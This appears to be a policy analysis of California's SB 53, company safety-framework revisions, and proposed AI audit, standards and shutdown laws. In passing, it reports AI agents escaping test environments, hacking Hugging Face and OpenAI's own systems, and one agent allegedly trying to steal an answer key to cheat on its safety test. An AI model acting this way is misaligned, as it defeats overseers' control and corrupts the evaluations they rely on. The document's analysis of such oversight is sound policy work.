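Zhu also found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to about 48% when the 173 new commitments are included. Neither figure measures danger, because dropping one promise to pause could matter more than adding ten about paperwork. Companies announced improvements more readily than weakenings. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

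The lenient figure is safer to rely on. Claude models did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had designed the study, made the final decisions. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether an announcement was clear or vague, but agreed in 94% of cases about whether the company had mentioned the change at all. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies in the study.

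Six of the twelve revisions date from 2026, after SB 53 took effect:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent by the strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
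| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

Among revisions published with an account of what changed, the account left out 60% of changes in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones, by the strict standard. Eight revisions are too few to show that SB 53 made no difference. But a large effect was unlikely, because the law requires a company to justify material changes, not to list every change.

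Zhu found no published justification for the xAI revision. Not publishing one looks like a violation of SB 53 if xAI met the revenue threshold. But LawAI did not class xAI as a large developer in January, and the act doesn't define a "material modification".

Developers had earlier loosened some of their promises through small edits. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The 2025 revision referred only to "historical rates", although the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. SaferAI found that xAI committed in its February 2025 framework to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the August version said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also weakened a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, saying instead that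 it "may" do so.

### Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment.

In a long justification, Anthropic (2026) said it had expected its capability thresholds to give clear warnings, but found that a model could pass most of the quick biology tests and the company still could not show that the risk was high. Even an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model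 weights "currently not possible".

The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a public roadmap of goals, which Anthropic calls nonbinding, and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. Outside experts must review those reports in some circumstances, though none of Anthropic's models required this when the policy came out. An April update clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which it could already do before it made any promise.

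The justification is much fuller than SB 53 requires, and the point about competitors is reasonable, because a pause by one company achieves less if its rivals continue. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason. Anthropic says it added safeguards as a precaution in uncertain cases, which suggests that a company can follow a strict rule without a definite test result. The justification also left out some changes. Zhu found no mention that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

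People had relied on the old promise. In the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3*, a critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. This is one person's recollection, but Anthropic's responsibility for giving that impression is accepted elsewhere in the discussion.

The rewrite may have had little effect on Anthropic's legal duties. The company calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to help meet SB 53's requirements. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy might therefore not violate the duty to follow a framework, though misleading the public about it could still violate the law. Zhu adds that the compliance framework's changelog covers four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from its portal, so readers can't check the changelog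 against them.

Anthropic has also admitted breaking its own rules. A 2024 review, included in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), found that the company had finished one set of tests three days late and left basic techniques out of others. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and extended the testing interval from three months to six. Outsiders would probably not have discovered these small lapses.

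### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected to OpenAI's early February release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

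OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it calls long-range autonomy, and that this model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI has no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the rule did not look ambiguous to him.

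Nolan's account doesn't quote the disputed passage in full, so readers can't tell from it who was right. But only OpenAI could have removed the ambiguity in advance, and it did so only in the report that defended the release. If companies can interpret unclear rules in their own favour when defending a release, the duty to follow a framework is weak.

The dispute shows disclosure working as intended up to a point, since outsiders compared a published rule with a published safety report and made a specific accusation. Any penalty was up to the Attorney General, whose office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

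### Enforcement and incident reports

The Hugging Face attack drew a stronger response. On August 4, 2026, several states sent OpenAI a letter saying that the agent was trying to steal an answer key so that it could cheat on its own safety test (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said on September 30 that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). California has since sued OpenAI, but there appears to have been no fine under SB 53 as of early December.

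Until the state issues its first yearly summary in 2027, outsiders can't tell whether developers have filed many incident reports under SB 53 or none. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Attorney General must also begin a yearly summary of whistleblowers' reports that year.

### What companies had to disclose and what they volunteered

The public learned about the most serious events of 2026 largely from disclosures that SB 53 did not require. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to disclose the pause publicly, or even to file an incident report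 unless the model had deceived OpenAI or hurt someone.

Outside evaluators also gained more access that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

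| Information | Required by SB 53? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers' frameworks and summaries of risk tests | Yes | The public, with redactions |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Yes | State officials |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | State officials |
| OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack | No, in the state's view | The public |
| OpenAI's account of its September pause | Probably not | The public |
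| Access for evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | No | The evaluators, who can publish findings |

This access could be an improvement. As recently as January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that developers' safety reports often mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms and gave few details about their methods. By some analyses, the quality of this reporting had declined.

The companies were also under pressure when they announced the new access. OpenAI's models had already attacked another company, and California was investigating and considering stricter rules. Constantin reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack. If the companies' openness depends on such pressure, it may fade once the pressure eases, and no law stops either company from ending the access.

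### Whether safety improved as well

Companies now publish more safety documents than they did in 2023, but it is much harder to show that this has made their models safer. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that evidence on how well risk management works in practice "remains limited", partly because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. They also thought it was too early to assess SB 53's effects. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary promises, which found that companies did best at measures such as watermarking AI-made content and worst at securing model weights, which matters far more for preventing a catastrophe.

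The best evidence that a framework changed a company's behaviour comes from Anthropic. The company says its policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that some other companies adopted similar ones. It put its filters into use in May 2025. This is Anthropic's own account, and it describes what happened under a voluntary policy, months before SB 53 passed. Bengio and colleagues report that attempts to bypass models' safeguards had been succeeding less often, though still at a relatively high rate. That is an improvement in safety itself, but better technical research, rather than disclosure, could explain it.

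The events of 2026 suggest otherwise, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all published frameworks when their agents escaped test environments. Nobody knows how many more escapes there would have been without the frameworks, or how many earlier ones went unnoticed. OpenAI's decision to train without live internet access is a concrete safety measure, but the company made it after its own models escaped, not because a document it had to publish revealed the danger.

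## Adding verification, minimum standards and the power to stop a model

A large developer might promise in its framework that outside biologists will test whether each new model helps novices make a virus. SB 53 gives officials few ways to respond if the company skips the test and nobody tells them, if the test is so easy that a dangerous model passes, or if the danger becomes clear only after millions of people have the model. Legislators and officials have now proposed a remedy for each problem. Verification would reveal the skipped test, a minimum standard would let the state decide how hard the test has to be, and a stop power would let an official order the company to withdraw the model or shut it down. Together they would fill three of the four gaps that ARI found in SB 53, leaving only the slow updating of the law.

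### California's two audit laws

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and that AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

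The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analysed the June version of the bill, distinguishes verification organisations from ordinary auditors. An auditor checks whether an AI system meets the legal minimum, while a verification organisation can also judge whether it goes well beyond that and follows the best current practice. For example, an auditor might confirm that the biologists ran their test, and a verification organisation might add that the test was too easy.

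AB 1405 deals with auditors' independence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a version of the bill under which auditors could have no financial interest in the company except their fee, could not take a job there within 12 months of the audit, and had to keep their documentation for at least ten years. Because the company still pays the fee, auditors have the same reason to be lenient as in Illinois.

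StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls the laws "audit requirements", which is misleading because they regulate auditors but don't require frontier developers to hire one. Early versions of SB 53 and three other California AI bills would have required audits, but legislators dropped the requirement each time.

The Assembly committee blamed these failures on the lack of rules about who may audit AI and by what standards. Business groups had objected that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". SB 813 and AB 1405 address this by creating the profession before requiring anyone to use it. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed them, arguing that California would be setting its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed.

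### The September order and the November report

Nine days after signing the audit laws, Newsom issued an executive order that sped them up. The State of California now has until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for verification organisations, and until December 1, 2027, to set up the register, 13 months before the legal deadline. The order also asked state agencies whether California could feasibly do four more things:

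- place verification organisations inside large developers' offices to carry out periodic audits and tests;
- have outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already produce;
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control events like those of the summer.

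Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the kill switch had been part of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

According to the Governor of California, the agencies' report, published on November 18, recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and that outsiders test models throughout training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, companies would have to report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The September order had not mentioned baseline standards or self-improvement.

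The recommendations have no legal force until legislators act on them. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Similar ideas have come up in Britain, where a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on the same day. It lists independent verification and a "power to stop" among the gaps in British rules.

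### How standards and shutdown orders could work

A minimum standard needs a way to match safeguards to danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, adapts the approach used in laboratories, which must take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. Federal agencies would sort AI into hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set safeguards for each level. A model that gives novices a little help with a virus might need filters, while one that could guide them through the whole process might be available only to approved laboratories.

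Some developers want such standards. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that does not meet high safety standards. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

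The main difficulty, as Coglianese and Lazer's theory implies, is that officials can't measure the risk of a catastrophe. But a standard can prescribe a test instead of a level of risk. The state could require that biologists independent of the company set the questions, and that the company remove the model's safeguards before testing it, since an attacker might do the same. This would prevent a company from choosing a test it knows its model will pass, though it wouldn't guarantee safety.

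The power to stop a model requires a legal right to order a shutdown, since the company may refuse to do it voluntarily, and a technical ability to find and shut down every running copy. Neither works on stolen copies or copies the developer has published for download. The power therefore works best for models that run only on the developer's own servers, and it makes protecting the weights more important.

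### AB 1 and SB 27

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced two bills based on the report. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. The table draws on Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) and on *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), in which a blogger reads through the bills and endorses both.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
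| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Threshold of 10^25 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour |
| Agent escapes like those of summer 2026 | Not reportable, in the state's view of the best-known case | Reportable |
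| Outside checks | None required | Evaluators inside large developers, assigned by the state |
| Emergency powers | None | The Office of Emergency Services can issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information |

Having the state assign the evaluators avoids the main weakness of Illinois's audits, which is that each developer chooses its own auditor. The spending threshold would also cover a start-up that has spent heavily on a frontier model but has little revenue.

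SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, aims to slow AI development. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that frontier developers would have to publish monthly accounts of how they divide computing power between safety research and advancing their models. Independent evaluators would check the accounts, and the Office of Emergency Services could limit model deployment. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would cap the share of computing power a company uses for AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and delay the use of new models in that research. It could also lead to limits on how fast capabilities grow.

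A cap on the share of computing used for AI research would let that research grow whenever a company bought more chips. Under a 20% limit, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for research. If it bought another 100,000 to serve its customers, it could use 40,000 for research. The cap would slow a company that has a fixed number of chips, but the industry keeps buying more. Companies would also have a reason to relabel research as ordinary product work, so the rule would depend on evaluators who could tell the difference.

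The December 7 package also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, as KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27. Neither has had a vote, and the legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027.

### The proposals in Congress

A bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three later proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. An early text of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden new state laws on several subjects.

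| Measure | Verification | Minimum standards | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire them | Voluntary in the June version of SB 813 | No | Signed September 9 |
| California's November report | Throughout a model's life | Yes, for all AI companies | Yes, in an emergency | Recommendations |
| AB 1 | Evaluators inside large developers | Risk assessment before internal use and release | Yes, through emergency orders | Introduced December 7 |
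| SB 27 | Checks on monthly reports | Limits on AI research and minimum safety spending | Yes, through limits on deployment | Introduced December 7 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal evaluations | No binding ones | Yes | Proposed and since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Federal evaluations | Approval before release | Yes | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Yes | Discussion draft |

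The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would give officials the most control over an ordinary release, because a developer would have to wait for permission even if nobody had found a problem. Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. According to Kuang, Trump wants faster AI development and has called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

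### Who would do the checking

Qualified auditors are scarce, but how much that matters depends on how many companies need one. Anthropic gives six METR staff access to its offices and systems. If ten frontier developers each hosted a team that size, they would need 60 evaluators. That is a lot for a young profession, but California could train or recruit that many within a few years. Verifying every company that makes AI products would take thousands. This is a good reason to prefer AB 1, which covers only frontier developers, to the November report's recommendation, which covers all AI companies.

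The state's limited expertise is another problem. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the seven-member commission in the June version of SB 813 couldn't understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. That was a fair criticism of a body meant to set standards for all of them, but frontier safety is a narrower subject, and private evaluators can supply much of the knowledge. A public official still has to make the decision to stop a model, weighing the danger against the harm to people who rely on it. The Office of Emergency Services knows about disasters but has little experience with AI. AB 1's evaluators could help by telling the office within hours what has happened inside the company.

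Experts also move between companies and government. One person who worked on the Carnegie report by Ziosi and co-authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. Officials who hope to work for a developer may hesitate to offend it. A 12-month ban like AB 1405's would make this less likely, but because the field is so small, it might also deter good people from working for the state.

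### When the tests are unreliable

Verification is worth little if the tests themselves are poor, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently in real use.

One reply is that evaluators can check some things without predicting a model's behaviour. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators inside a company examine how it monitors its AI agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended. The first two are ordinary security questions. An evaluator could check whether a test environment has an unguarded route to the internet without knowing whether the model will use it. Such checks might have exposed the weakness behind the Hugging Face attack, whereas an outsider who tested only the finished model would have had little chance of finding it.

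Unreliable tests also make a shutdown order more likely to stop a safe model. Suppose 2 in 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It would flag about 11 models in 100 (1.6 dangerous and 9.8 safe), so only about 14% of flagged models would be dangerous.

Even so, a short stop may be worthwhile. A two-week stop that costs $40 million is justified if stopping a dangerous model would prevent more than about $285 million of harm ($40 million ÷ 0.14). A permanent ban that costs $1 billion would have to prevent more than about $7 billion. A weak test can therefore justify a pause for further testing when the potential harm is too small to justify a ban. The same reasoning favours emergency orders that expire unless officials find better evidence.

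### Capture and delay

Capture means that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. The 2025 version of SB 813 shows how this could happen. If a private body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that the developer was not liable for harm the model caused, although a victim could have tried to prove otherwise. Developers would have wanted certification for this protection, and certifiers would have competed for their business, perhaps by making certification easier to get. The June 2026 version did not include this protection.

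Companies can also influence rules before they pass. CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. Microsoft advises governments to build on industry's existing standards but keep authority over the requirements. This is sensible as long as governments keep that authority, because the leading companies would already meet a standard copied from current practice.

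Mowshowitz rejects the charge of regulatory capture, arguing that AB 1 and SB 27 restrict only frontier developers and so put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That answers the claim that these companies want rules to keep out small competitors, but not the worry that they might end up with lenient evaluators.

Companies probably object most to delay. Waiting for approval postpones the benefits of a good model as well as the dangers of a bad one, and competitors in other countries might not have to wait. Evaluators who work inside a company can shorten the wait by starting their checks during training. A common rule might make some delays easier to accept, since it would hold back competitors too. White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the press conference introducing SB 27 that companies neglect basic safety practices because they are unwilling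 to fall behind.

Verification may also come too late. Even on Newsom's faster schedule, the register of auditors won't open until the end of 2027. AB 1's emergency powers could be useful sooner, because an official can order a shutdown before the auditing system is complete.

### What prompted the proposals

Defenders of SB 53 hoped that its reports would teach officials enough to write better rules. Stronger rules are now under consideration but, judging by the public evidence, SB 53's reports were not the main reason. Newsom's order cites "revelations" that AI agents had hacked other companies and that people had apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI. It also cites calls for regulation from company leaders. Kuang also mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, warning that AI could "kill all humans".

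Much of the information about the agents came from the companies themselves. For example, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1, gives this reliance on companies as a reason for the bill. She says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's reporting threshold, so the public knows about them largely because companies chose to disclose them.

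Confidential reports may have influenced officials in ways the public can't see. But legislators introduced the new bills before the first yearly summary of incidents, which is due on January 1, 2027.

Even if SB 53 taught legislators little about the dangers of AI, it helped them find defects in the law itself. Because it defined a critical safety incident, officials could compare the July attack with the definition and see that the law didn't cover it. The September order asked for a wider definition, and AB 1 contains one. AB 1 also amends SB 53 instead of starting again, so legislators can argue about deadlines and thresholds without first agreeing on what a frontier developer is.

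Relying on companies' announcements is risky because the incidents they announce may not be typical. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and that company could have made the attack public itself. When an agent escapes but harms nobody outside its developer, there is no outside victim to disclose it. A wider reporting duty would matter most in those cases, though the developer would still have to notice the escape and obey the law.

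### Whether self-improving AI is a hazard or a risk factor

The proposed cap on self-improvement fits the focus of the past several years' official assessments on conditions shared by many dangers, because self-improvement is better understood as a risk factor than as a particular danger. When a model designs its own successor, the harm would come from what the successor does, such as helping someone make a virus or escaping its developer's control. Self-improvement could worsen several hazards at once, as well as other risk factors. If models improve faster, regulators fall further behind, and evaluators have less time to test each model.

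Amodei lists four areas that outsiders should test: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research "that could accelerate these other risks". The first three are hazards, and the fourth is a condition that could make them more likely.

SB 53 responds to one shared risk factor, information asymmetry, mainly with disclosure. A cap on automated research would restrict a shared risk factor directly, much as a speed limit restricts driving fast whether or not anyone has crashed. The potential benefit is large because the cap could reduce several hazards at once, but the potential loss is also large because automated research could produce better medicines and safety methods.

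Mowshowitz reports that AB 1 would treat self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right. This classification is slightly odd but legally useful. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single large incident, and it would be hard to show in advance which incident a self-improving model might cause. If the law names self-improvement as a risk, officials can require developers to assess it without predicting whether it will lead to a virus, a cyberattack or something nobody has thought of.
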